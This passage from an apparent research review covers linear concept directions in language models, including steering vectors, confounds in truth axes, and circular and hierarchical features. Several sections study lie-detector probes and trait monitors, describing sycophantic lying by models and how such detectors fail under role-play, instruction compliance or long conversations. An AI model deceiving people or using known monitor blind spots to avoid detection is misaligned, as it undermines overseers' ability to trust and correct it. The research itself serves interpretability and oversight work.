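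The other is how cleanly the two groups separate along the direction. If we rescale the projections so that the groups' averages are at +1 and −1, the separation is

d′ = 2 / s

where s is the typical spread within a group. With bell curves, a d′ of 3 means that 93% of the training texts fall on the correct side of zero, and a d′ of 1 means 69%. It makes sense that this matters for steering. Adding the vector once moves an activation by exactly the gap between the two averages, and if texts of the same kind already differ by more than that, the push is small compared with the ordinary variation.

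Both checks need almost no extra computation, because they use activations the researcher has already recorded. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used d′ to choose a layer in newer Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. On multiple-choice questions about five behaviours, steering at the layer with the highest d′ gave a median of 83% of the improvement available at the best layer. Trying the top three layers raised this to 97%, with 15 test runs instead of 110. The method worked about as well when the models wrote full answers, with medians of 90% to 100% for the top three layers.

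Predicting whether steering will succeed on a single input is harder. Hundia and colleagues tried to predict it from where the steered activation fell on the line between the two averages. This worked for multiple-choice questions when d′ was high, but was inconsistent for longer answers. We can't yet tell which responses the steering will fail on, although we can choose a reasonable layer in advance.

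The wording of the training prompts affects a vector's direction more than how well it steers. Braun and colleagues built vectors from the same questions in seven formats, for example with or without instructions to show the trait. Cosine similarities between the resulting vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, though the vectors steered about equally well on average. Sampling error can't explain the differences in direction, since vectors from different random samples of 200 or more questions in the same format had similarities above 0.99. So an axis that barely changes with a new sample of questions can still change a lot with the prompt format. Two directions can also be nearly at right angles and have similar effects, which makes it hard to call either one the location of the trait.

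### Character traits and emotions

Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have applied the same method to chatbots' character traits. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), a summary of their paper, presents directions for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. To build a direction, the researchers give the model instructions that encourage a trait and instructions that discourage it, collect its answers to the same questions under both, and take the difference in mean activations. The summary reports that these directions can be used to monitor a model's character during use, and to predict and control how training changes it.

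Difference in means again did much worse than prompting at bringing out these traits, although trained vectors at every layer came close to prompting or beat it. Heyman and Vandeputte compared methods at equal levels of coherence, so that no method could win by producing extreme nonsense. These are the average scores, out of 100, for how strongly the answers showed the three traits:

| Method | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion |
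|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, one layer | 29 | 30 | 35 |
| Trained vector, one layer | 57 | 50 | 49 |
| Trained vectors, every layer | 96 | 91 | 84 |
| Prompting | 92 | 96 | 72 |

Xenos and colleagues got much better results for difference in means when they steered models towards basic emotions such as anger and joy. They took the highest score at which the text remained fluent and relevant:

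| Method | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Qwen 3, 8 billion | Gemma 2, 9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 17 | 20 | 23 |
| Difference in means | 59 | 62 | 79 |
| Prompting | 74 | 66 | 77 |

The emotions may be easier to steer than the traits. But the comparison also depends on the prompt, because difference in means looks competitive next to a basic prompt but weak next to a good one. Xenos and colleagues used one short instruction per emotion, while they tuned the steering strength for each emotion separately. The instructions for the character traits came from a pipeline designed to bring those traits out.

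Neither experiment can show what the vectors represent. Steering with the emotion vectors of Sofroniew and colleagues also changes Claude's behaviour, but *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) points out that this would happen whether the vectors represent emotions or the kinds of situation in which people usually have them. The stories used to build the vectors can't separate the two, because a desperate character is nearly always in a desperate situation.

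## Does an axis measure its named concept or something correlated with it?

The overlap between desperate emotions and desperate situations is one case of a general problem. Subtracting one pole from the other removes only what the poles have in common on average, and every other difference stays in the axis, whatever name the researcher gives it. If the soft pole words are also more pleasant and more common than the hard ones, the axis is roughly

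axis = softness + pleasantness + frequency

where each term is as large as the gap between the poles in that respect.

### A softness axis that measures goodness

People tend to rate soft things as good. Suppose their ratings of softness are

S = 0.6 G + 0.8 U

where G is goodness and U is everything about softness that has nothing to do with goodness. G and U are independent and have a variance of 1, so S does too (0.36 + 0.64 = 1).

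Suppose an axis built from soft and hard words measures only goodness. Its scores would still correlate with the softness ratings at 0.6, well within the range of 0.3 to 0.8 that the language-model studies reported, but the axis couldn't distinguish a soft thing from a hard thing that is equally good.

The partial correlation can reveal this. It is the correlation between the axis scores A and the ratings S after removing whatever goodness predicts in each:

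r(A, S | G) = (r_AS − r_AG · r_SG) / √((1 − r_AG²)(1 − r_SG²))

A real axis would measure goodness with some random error. If it correlates with goodness at 0.9, it correlates with the softness ratings at 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The numerator is then 0.54 − 0.9 × 0.6, so the partial correlation is zero. (With no error at all, the formula gives 0/0, because the axis scores don't vary once goodness is fixed.)

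A small positive partial correlation isn't enough to show that an axis measures its named concept, because the goodness ratings are noisy too. If their reliability is 0.8, holding them fixed removes only part of the effect of real goodness, and the same useless axis gets a partial correlation of about 0.22.

A high partial correlation can also mislead. An axis with scores of 0.8 G + 0.6 U has a partial correlation of 1, because only softness is left after removing goodness. But the axis still gives goodness too much weight, because its correlation with goodness is 0.8, compared with 0.6 for the softness ratings. It makes sense to report both the partial correlation and the axis's correlation with goodness.

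Neither Kozlowski and colleagues nor Kozlowski and Boutyline report partial correlations, although their survey includes good–bad ratings of the same words. Some of their other results suggest that not every axis simply measures goodness. In the 2025 study, scores on different axes correlated less with each other than people's ratings on the same scales did. In the 2026 study, if all the axes measured goodness, their vectors would have lain almost along one line, but even three components accounted for less than half of their variance. But random error in the axes could produce both patterns, so we still don't know how well the softness axis measures softness itself.

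### Whether to remove the overlap

Park and colleagues' causal inner product is a way to separate concepts by changing how we compute dot products. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely regardless of the other's value. Language and sex are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. English–French and English–Russian are not, because a word can't change from English to both French and Russian at once.

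If we pick a word at random from the vocabulary and learn that it is French, we learn almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Park and colleagues therefore assume that words' scores on separable concepts are independent across the vocabulary. This assumption leaves one free number per dimension. They set all of these to 1 and get

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Σ⁻¹ b

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the model's output vectors, the ones it uses to score candidates for the next word.

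Suppose word vectors have a variance of 4 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, and the two are uncorrelated. Let the soft axis be (2, 1) and the kind axis (2, −1). Their ordinary dot product is 4 − 1 = 3, which gives a cosine of 0.6. The causal inner product divides each term by the variance of its coordinate, which gives 4/4 − 1/1 = 0, so the axes are at right angles under it. We get the same answer if we first whiten the vectors, here by dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, and then take the ordinary dot product.

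In LLaMA-2, most pairs of the 27 concepts were nearly perpendicular under the whitened inner product. This alone is weak evidence that whitening separates concepts, because random directions in thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. Related concepts, such as different verb forms, still overlapped, which is stronger evidence. The direction from common to uncommon words overlapped with many unrelated concepts under the ordinary dot product but much less after whitening, so whitening can remove much of the confounding from word frequency.

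When Kozlowski and colleagues whitened their embeddings, the average correlation with human ratings fell by about 20%. They take the fall as evidence that the overlap between concepts is part of the words' meaning, since people's judgements draw on it too. They also cite a 1986 argument by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart that overlapping representations let a network generalise from one concept to a related one.

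That 20% fall is hard to interpret. In the example with goodness, an axis that matched the softness ratings perfectly would correlate with them at 1. Removing goodness from it would leave U, which measures exactly what is specific to softness but correlates with the ratings at 0.8, also a fall of 20%. A third possibility is that whitening magnified noise, because it stretches the directions in which words barely differ.

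Partial correlations before and after whitening would help show whether whitening improves the softness axis. If the axis predicts softness better after whitening, with goodness held fixed, then whitening has improved the axis, and if it predicts softness worse, whitening has damaged it.

The theory also has a gap, because the formula assumes that causally separable concepts are uncorrelated across words. Softness and kindness seem to be causally separable, since a soft thing can be cruel and a hard thing can be kind, but people's ratings of the two are correlated across words. The assumption is plausible for French and male, but not for the kinds of scales Kozlowski and colleagues studied. Like Park and colleagues' theorems, the formula also covers only the last layer.

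Whether to remove the overlap between soft and kind probably depends on what the axis is for. The overlap is worth keeping to predict what people will call soft. Removing it is worth trying to find out whether a model distinguishes soft from kind, or to steer one without the other. Kozlowski and colleagues accept that removing overlap by whitening reduces side effects.

### Truth and likelihood

An axis meant to measure truth in a language model could easily measure how likely the text is instead, because true statements are usually also more likely text. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) took the difference between the mean activations for simple true and false statements in LLaMA-2 models. The truth of a statement correlated with the log-probability that the largest model gave it, at 0.85 for statements that a city is in some country and at 0.95 for translations of Spanish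 words.

*The Geometry of Truth* used negation to make true statements less likely than false ones. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model's most likely country is France, which makes the statement false. The correlation between truth and likelihood was −0.63 for negated city statements and −0.89 for negated translations. The paper also built a likelihood direction from non-factual text that ended in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely. Classifiers based on this direction worked on translations without negation but did worse than chance where truth and likelihood were opposed. So the models represented something relevant to truth beyond likelihood.

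Steering gave a less clear result. Marks and Tegmark added or subtracted each direction while the model judged whether translations were true. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model became as confident in the wrong verdict as it normally is in the right one.

| Texts behind the direction | 13 billion, false to true | 13 billion, true to false | 70 billion, false to true | 70 billion, true to false |
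|---|---|---|---|---|
| City statements | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| City statements and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The likelihood direction detected truth poorly, but in the larger model it was better than the plain city direction at making the model treat false statements as true. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because truth and likelihood nearly coincide for the translations. Repeating the test on negated translations would show whether they are right. Until then, the steering results are weak evidence of whether the directions represent truth or likelihood.

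Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) were more sceptical in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They retrained truth classifiers of an earlier design on a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters. Depending on the layer, these correctly classified 81% to 83% of scientific statements but only 37% to 41% of negated ones. Adding the original scientific statements and negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements to only 53% to 60%. A score well below 50% means that the classifier was detecting a property that goes with truth in the original statements but with falsehood in the negated ones, as likelihood does.

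Their classifiers were small neural networks on late layers, so the failure doesn't directly show that a difference in means would fail too, but their objection about labels applies to both methods. Researchers can label only statements whose truth is clear, and such statements also tend to be commonly believed, easy to check online and acceptable to scientists. A detector of any of these properties would pass the test. Including common misconceptions in the dataset could separate truth from common belief, but no labelled dataset can separate truth from "accepted by whoever wrote the labels". Marks and Tegmark concede that their data can't distinguish truth from common belief.

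*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) avoids some of these confounds by using artificial data. Each subject has one correct attribute, and a small share of the training examples have a random one instead, so truth can't coincide with style or topic. A direction separating true from false examples still emerged. However, because errors are rare, the correct attribute is also the likely one, so the direction could represent likelihood rather than truth.

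*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) suggests that truth classifiers may measure what a model believes, which can differ from the facts, and reports that these belief signals predict when a model will retract an answer. For a lie detector, the model's belief may be a better target than the facts.

### When the true answer breaks an instruction

The most thorough test of rivals so far is by von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They took eight earlier linear classifiers for truth, lies or deception and built three datasets, each of which sets truth against one rival:

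- For likelihood, the prompt contains examples in which wrong answers earn points, so the model expects another wrong answer.
- For persona belief, the model plays someone who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13.
- For compliance, the prompt asks for the answer in square brackets, and the choice is between a correct answer in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets.

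The table shows AUROC scores for Llama 3.3 70B, so 0.5 is chance and 0 means that every false answer outranks every true one.

| Training data | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statements and their negations | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| Facts, with instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Role-play with a motive to be honest or to deceive | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
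| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Statements, negations and forced wrong answers (new) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The classifier in the first row uses the kind of data that Marks and Tegmark recommended, and it passes the likelihood test almost perfectly. This is good evidence for their view that the direction doesn't just track likelihood. But the classifier nearly always ranks a wrong answer in the correct brackets above a correct answer in the wrong brackets. The direction may track something broader than truth, such as whether a response is acceptable.

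The last row shows a classifier that von Klinski and colleagues designed. Its extra training questions come with an instruction to answer incorrectly, which makes the true answer both unlikely and contrary to the instruction. They say the perfect scores are therefore unsurprising. A better test is their role-play data, in which the model plays characters such as a flat-earther. When they placed true and false answers after the same role-play prompt, the new classifier scored 0.98 and the best earlier one scored 0.90.

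In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" classifier was nearly perfect on all three tests but scored only 0.17 on the role-play data. None of the three rival explanations accounts for this, so there are probably others.

Another approach holds truth fixed and varies the other concept that the axis might be measuring. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, 2026) had models play historical figures and measured the truth scores of false statements that those figures would have believed, such as that light travels through an aether. On their scale, false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. After they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to play the figures, these statements scored 0.43, only 0.05 higher than before.

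So role-play hardly changed the scores, but the statements must have started at about 0.38, which is high for falsehoods. The classifier may partly respond to how often people have asserted a claim. Historical claims may also be less clear-cut than the statements that set the scale, since true claims from the same periods scored 0.86 rather than 1. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their classifiers may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

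### Checks for noise and checks for confounds

Matching the two poles on a confound keeps it from entering the axis. For softness, about half the pairs should have the pleasant word at the soft end ("gentle" and "harsh") and half at the hard end ("soggy" and "crisp"), so that pleasantness cancels in the average. With texts, both sides should share the same context. One of von Klinski and colleagues' eight classifiers scored 0.86 on role-play data when true answers followed a neutral prompt and false ones followed a role-play prompt. It scored 0.44 when both followed the role-play prompt, so the first score had depended on the difference between the prompts.

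Testing an axis on held-out pole words shows whether it works beyond the words used to build it. But an axis that measures a confound will usually pass too, since a held-out soft word is probably also pleasant. A better test uses words for which the concept and the confound predict opposite results, such as "slime", which is soft but unpleasant, and "diamond", which is hard but attractive. A pure good–bad axis would get both wrong, just as the likelihood direction got negated statements wrong.

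Comparing an axis with random directions is useful mostly for steering and removal. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), removing the component along a truth axis made truth easier to read from small models in 17 of 18 interventions, while removing a random direction changed nothing. This is weak evidence that the axis measures truth, because a random direction contains almost nothing of any particular concept, and a likelihood direction would also pass the test.

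Shuffling the pole words is a harder test. For each antonym pair, you pick at random which word counts as soft, then build the axis as usual. Ten pairs give 512 different axes (not counting reversed copies), few enough to try them all. If many of them match the softness ratings as well as the real axis does, the real result could be luck. But the test can't show whether the axis measures softness or goodness. Shuffling mixes good and bad words across the poles along with soft and hard ones, so a good–bad axis would still beat the shuffled ones.

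A trained classifier can learn a task that the activations don't really encode, so its accuracy needs a separate check. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word a random part of speech and kept it the same in every sentence. A classifier can get these labels right only by memorising words. On activations from the language model ELMo, a linear classifier was 97.2% accurate on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two were about equally accurate on real parts of speech, but the network's accuracy was much weaker evidence that ELMo encodes them, because the network was better at memorising words.

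The gap in accuracy between real and random labels is only a rough guide. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these control tasks don't resemble language, because they require a word like "love" to be always a noun or always a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that looked the least trustworthy by this measure and the most trustworthy by another.

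A difference in means can also fit random labels. Suppose 200 texts have random activations that vary equally in 4,096 dimensions, and the texts are split at random into two equal groups. The difference in means separates these groups with a d′ of about 9, but it can't separate new texts at all. Real activations vary mostly in far fewer directions, so the effect is smaller, but it is still a good reason to measure separation on texts that weren't used to build the axis. Testing on new texts doesn't rule out a confound such as likelihood, because the activations encode that too.

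The most direct way to check whether an axis measures a suspected correlate is to build an axis for that correlate too. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, built axes for both concepts to find out why models often judge an argument's validity by whether its conclusion is true. Qwen2.5-32B recognised every valid argument with a true conclusion, but only 61% of valid arguments with a false one.

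One study computed a validity direction as the difference in means between valid and invalid arguments, and a truth direction as the difference in means between true and false statements. In the late layers of two Qwen models, the cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.48 to 0.64. Two control concepts, one of them harmlessness, had similarities to the validity direction of only about 0.1 and −0.15. Adding each direction flipped many of the models' judgements about the other property.

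The models' mistakes about validity can't be the main reason the validity and truth axes are similar. Bertolazzi and colleagues grouped the arguments by the model's verdicts instead of the correct answers, so a model that judged invalid arguments valid because their conclusions were true could have mixed truth into the validity axis. But the similarity was about the same when the models reasoned step by step, which removed most of those mistakes.

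A more serious concern is that the two directions may be similar in late layers because both prepare the model to output similar words. Bertolazzi and colleagues recorded activations just before the model answered, and "valid" and "invalid" are related in much the same way as "true" and "false". Having the models answer with arbitrary letters, with the letters' meanings switched in half of the questions, would show how much of the overlap remains.

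## Which concepts have no single, stable direction?

An axis without confounds can still mislead, because every method so far assumes that a concept lies along one straight line. But the days of the week form a cycle, animals fall into many classes with no opposites, and there may be several kinds of truth. Even when a line fits a concept, the positions of statements on it can change during a conversation.

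### Days on a circle

Monday follows Sunday, so the week has no natural ends to serve as poles. Suppose a model places the seven days evenly around a circle of radius 1, and we build an axis from the centre towards Monday. The day that comes k days after Monday then scores

cos(360° × k/7)

The last column of the table shows the scores after tilting the axis 13 degrees towards Tuesday.

| Day | Axis towards Monday | Tilted axis |
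|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.00 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | −0.78 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.97 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.43 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | 0.43 |

On the first axis, Tuesday ties with Sunday, Wednesday with Saturday, and Thursday with Friday. Tilting the axis breaks the ties but puts Wednesday between Sunday and Saturday, and no single axis can keep every pair of neighbouring days next to each other. A quantity that varies continuously around a circle has ties on every axis, because any score between the two extremes belongs to two points on the circle, one on each side of the axis. Adding a second axis at a right angle to the first solves both problems.

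In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found such circles using sparse autoencoders, which are penalized for using many features at once. Two features could describe a circle, but nearly every point would need both, so an autoencoder tends instead to learn many features around the circle, each similar to its neighbours. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped features by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the shapes. Days of the week and months each lay in order around a circle in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, as did the years of the 20th century in GPT-2.

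They also scored 1,000 GPT-2 groups on how badly each one breaks down into simpler parts, and the three circles ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. They found few other shapes they could interpret, and they don't know whether such shapes are rare or the method misses them.

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. GPT-2 got only 8, so a model can have the circle without doing the task well. The researchers then moved the activation at the word "Monday" to another day's place on the circle and set everything else in that activation to its average over all the prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. The circle's two coordinates therefore contained nearly all the information about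 the day that the models used in this task.

It's less clear that the circle represents times between the days. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated this with clock times in Llama 3.1 8B. The clock times moved the activation by at most 6 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far as the clock times did. Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally long push along a direction for early and late, outside the circle, changed it by one to two hours.

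Uncertainty about the day doesn't produce activations between the days on the circle either. When a sentence left it unclear whether the day was Monday or Tuesday, the activation mostly stayed in line with one of the two and moved towards the circle's centre. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. Days are discrete, so a continuous quantity such as colour might behave differently.

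A simple test for a curve is to compare the steps between neighbouring values. On a straight line, all the steps are parallel. On a circle of seven evenly spaced days, the steps from Monday to Tuesday and from Thursday to Friday point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.90. Averaging each value's activations over many sentences before comparing steps keeps noise from hiding the pattern.

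### Categories without an opposite

"Animal" has no opposite. We can build an axis from mammals to birds, but it is of little use for describing fish. If mammals, birds, fish and reptiles are represented by vectors of equal length at right angles to one another, then fish and reptiles both score zero on the mammal–bird axis. The four categories form the corners of a tetrahedron, and any single line that separates them all puts them in an arbitrary order.

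In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) extended the earlier theory of word pairs by giving each category its own vector. An axis is then the difference between two of these vectors, such as bird minus mammal.

They also derived how a category should relate to its subcategories. If a vector represents "animal" and nothing more specific, adding it to the model's last activation shouldn't favour "dog" over "eagle" as the next word. The formula for next-word probabilities then requires the animal vector to have the same dot product with the whitened output vector of every animal word. The animal vector is therefore at a right angle to the vector for the difference between mammals and birds.

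Park and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2B with 593 noun categories from WordNet. They estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words and scored the rest. The theory predicts a score of 1 for members of a category and 0 for other words. The held-out members scored close to 1, and random words scored close to 0. When they shuffled the vectors among the words, the held-out members' scores fell to about 0.

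Adding the plant-to-animal direction raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average. It changed the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words by an average of only −0.06, but the standard deviation across word pairs was 1.2, and an increase of 1.2 multiplies the odds by more than three. So the direction is neutral between mammals and reptiles on average, but it can still favor one word in a particular pair.

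The right angles are weaker evidence than they look. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* repeated the analysis with made-up categories, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", and got similar right angles and figures. An untrained, random output matrix also produced them. Random vectors in Gemma 2B's 2,048 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and whitening pushes word vectors closer to perpendicular.

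This criticism applies to the plots but not to the test on held-out words, which the shuffled vectors failed. Park and colleagues also checked the right angles using a separate sample of words for each category, so that a category and its subcategory wouldn't match just because they shared words. The real vectors stayed close to perpendicular, while the shuffled ones had cosines of around −0.2. So a new set of categories should have to pass the test on held-out words, and perpendicularity alone should be treated as weak evidence.

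*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* also objects that words for joy scored about zero on the sadness vector, although joy and sadness are opposites. This would be a problem for anyone using the sadness vector alone as an axis, but not for subtracting one pole from the other, because joy minus sadness can still separate joy words from sadness words when the two vectors are at right angles.

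Word embeddings have the same hierarchical structure. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) assumed that words appear together more often the closer they are in WordNet's tree, and confirmed that this holds on average. From this assumption, they proved that for a regular tree, the main directions of variation in word2vec separate broad branches before narrow ones. In their example, one component splits plants from animals, and the next two split birds from fish and flowers from trees. They found much the same order in Gemma 2B's output vectors. A language model therefore needs no special mechanism for hierarchy to end up with this geometry, and the limits of using a single axis for categories already exist in word embeddings.

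Most of this work covers only words that are single tokens. According to Valois, Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Frame Representation Hypothesis*, these make up less than 1% of the entries in a multilingual version of WordNet for most models. Averaging a word's token vectors loses their order, and order can matter: in Gemma 2, "ad" followed by "mit" makes "admit", while "mit" followed by "ad" makes the Spanish word for "half". Valois and colleagues keep the vectors in order and compare two words position by position:

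similarity = (sum of dot products at matching positions) / √(k₁k₂)

where k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of tokens. A concept is then a sequence of average vectors instead of one direction. The method depends on how the tokenizer happens to split words, though. If it splits "unhappy" into "un" and "happy", a comparison with "happy" matches the wrong parts.

Activations from inside the model avoid some of this, since the last token's activation can reflect the whole word. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) uses such activations for names like "Babe Ruth". It replaces the single direction with a linear map from an item's activation at an earlier layer to the activation of its category, such as "baseball player", at a later layer.

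### Several kinds of truth

A concept can have a good pair of opposites and still split into subtypes with different directions. In the original study of word pairs in LLaMA-2, the relation of a part to its whole was the only one of 27 concepts without a clear single direction. *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs* (2025) suggests that this is because the direction varies with the kind of whole. In two LLaMA-2 models, it found only hints of one direction for parts in general, but more consistent directions for parts of vehicles and parts of mammals.

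In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested truth in a similar way. They collected five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction (such as who carried the One Ring) and ethical judgements. They also included sycophantic and "expectation-inverted" lying. In sycophantic lying, the model drops its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In expectation-inverted lying, the prompt asks for statements a dishonest person would make, so a true statement breaks the user's expectation and counts as the lie.

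Researchers trained a separate linear classifier on each of five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying, using activations from Llama 3.3 70B, and tested each classifier on the other kinds. Every classifier had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind, and those trained on the five kinds of truth worked well on each other. On the two kinds of lying, the truth classifiers scored about 0.55, close to guessing. The classifier trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the ordinary statements, which means it tended to rank false statements above true ones.

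When Ying and colleagues trained one classifier on all the kinds together, it did about as well on each as the best specialised classifier. A common direction therefore exists, and the separate classifiers missed it, presumably because their training data didn't favour it over other directions.

This common direction has to rank a true statement as a lie when the user asked for lies, so it can't be a direction for literal truth. The labels better fit something like "the response the situation calls for", which is close to the compliance that confounded other truth classifiers.

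Ying and colleagues also found that ordinary cosine similarity between two classifiers' directions accounted for only 56% of the variation in how well one classifier worked on the other's data, while a version that weights directions by how much the test activations vary along them accounted for 98%. This weighted version is the correlation between the scores that the two directions give to the test texts. Suppose the activations have a variance of 100 along one coordinate and 1 along another. The directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine of −0.8, so they look almost opposite, but their scores correlate at 0.83. A low cosine between two truth directions is therefore weak evidence that they measure different things, and comparing their scores on the same texts is a better check.

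The general direction also coexists with narrower ones. Ying and colleagues removed several general directions from the activations and trained new classifiers, each on one kind of statement. The classifiers were still accurate on their own kind but close to chance on the others. Other directions worked for only some kinds. But some of the narrow directions could be artefacts, because a language model wrote most of the statements and may have worded the false ones differently in each set.

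The narrow directions worked better for steering, but the effects were tiny. In Llama 3.1 8B, they raised the log-odds of the correct answer to factual questions over a wrong one by 0.05 on average (about a 5% increase in the odds), while the general direction lowered them by 0.07 (about a 7% decrease).

A direction that covers several kinds of truth in one model may also cover fewer after further training. Classifiers trained on four of the five kinds scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.62 in the chat version.

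The same test would also work for soft and hard. One could build separate axes from materials, sounds and sciences, then score each set of items on the other two axes. If the axes did not transfer, an axis built from all three sets would show whether the sets had anything in common.

### Answers that change sides during a conversation

The tests on truth mostly used short prompts. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined what happens to a factuality direction over a conversation in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They asked Gemma 3 27B yes/no questions, supplied both answers in turn, and recorded the activation at "Yes" or "No". They then trained a linear classifier to separate factual from non-factual answers, using general questions such as whether sound travels through a vacuum.

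Lampinen and colleagues first checked the classifier by telling the model it was opposite day and showing it a few reversed answers. The classifier then ranked the false answers as more factual. It may have learned only which answer the model was supposed to give, so they added opposite-day examples to its training data. The new classifier had to identify the factual answer with or without the instruction.

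They then replayed two written conversations, as though Gemma had taken part in them. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. After each turn, they measured the gap

score of the factual answer − score of the non-factual answer

summed over a set of questions. For general questions, the gap stayed roughly the same throughout. For questions about the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?", it went from positive to negative, so the classifier now favoured the answers that the researchers had labelled false.

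The model's own answers changed too. The table shows how often they were correct.

| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | not tested |
| Chakras | 78% | not tested | 0% |

The direction probably stayed useful while the answers about consciousness moved along it, because at the same point in the same conversation it still correctly sorted the scientific facts in the general questions. Refitting the classifier on general questions halfway through the conversation, and comparing the new direction with the original, would help show whether the direction itself had turned.

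If the direction had changed, a monitor would need a new direction for each stage of a conversation. If the answers moved instead, the direction may still measure what the model treats as correct in its current role, and refitting it on general questions would not make it detect claims that are false but fit the role.

Other results from Lampinen and colleagues also point to role-play. When the model played both sides of an argument about its consciousness, the scores shifted back and forth as the speaker changed. The scores hardly moved after a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, which the model had supposedly written at the user's request. Sturgeon and colleagues found only a small shift when models played historical figures, so the effect evidently depends on the role and the questions.

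The changes were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and slight in the 4-billion-parameter version. Steering could also have opposite effects at different points in a conversation, but those experiments intervened at a different position in the text, so they don't test the same activations.

The study used only a few conversations, most of them chosen to be dramatic, and each needed its own small set of questions. Whether a language model is conscious is a poor example of a settled fact, which is one reason the study included the chakras. Because the classifier reads the activation after the answer, the main experiment can't show that the model uses this direction to choose its answers. It does show that passing a test on general questions late in a conversation isn't enough. The test should also include questions about the conversation's topic.

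### When one line is good enough

In all these cases, a line can still be a useful approximation over a small range. On the circle of days, the straight line between two neighbours misses the arc by at most 10% of the radius, but between days three apart it misses by up to 78%. Even the larger error doesn't matter if nobody needs the values in between, because a line from Wednesday to Saturday still separates those two days.

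The weekday experiments support this reply in one important respect. Gupta and colleagues took 16-token excerpts from web pages, each ending in a day, and swapped in the other six days. Changing the earlier text moved all seven days together and left their arrangement much the same, so approximately

activation = part for the day + part for the context

Subtracting Tuesday's activation from Monday's in the same sentence cancels the context, so the local line between them points in nearly the same direction in every excerpt. The raw scores vary much more. Activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius across excerpts, while neighbouring days were 0.90 apart. Subtracting each excerpt's average over the seven days reduced the scatter to 0.23. A local axis therefore works better for comparing alternatives in one context than for comparing scores from different texts.

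The evidence supports a single direction for truth across a fairly wide range of plain statements, but it does not support extending that direction to sycophantic lies without training on them. It also supports a direction that separates two categories when every item belongs to one of them.

Researchers can test whether a concept has a single, stable direction by building the axis separately from different parts of the concept's intended range and comparing how the resulting axes score new items. If the scores agree, and a classifier with a second direction does no better on those items, one direction is enough for that range. If the second direction helps, averaging more examples into the first won't capture the information it adds.
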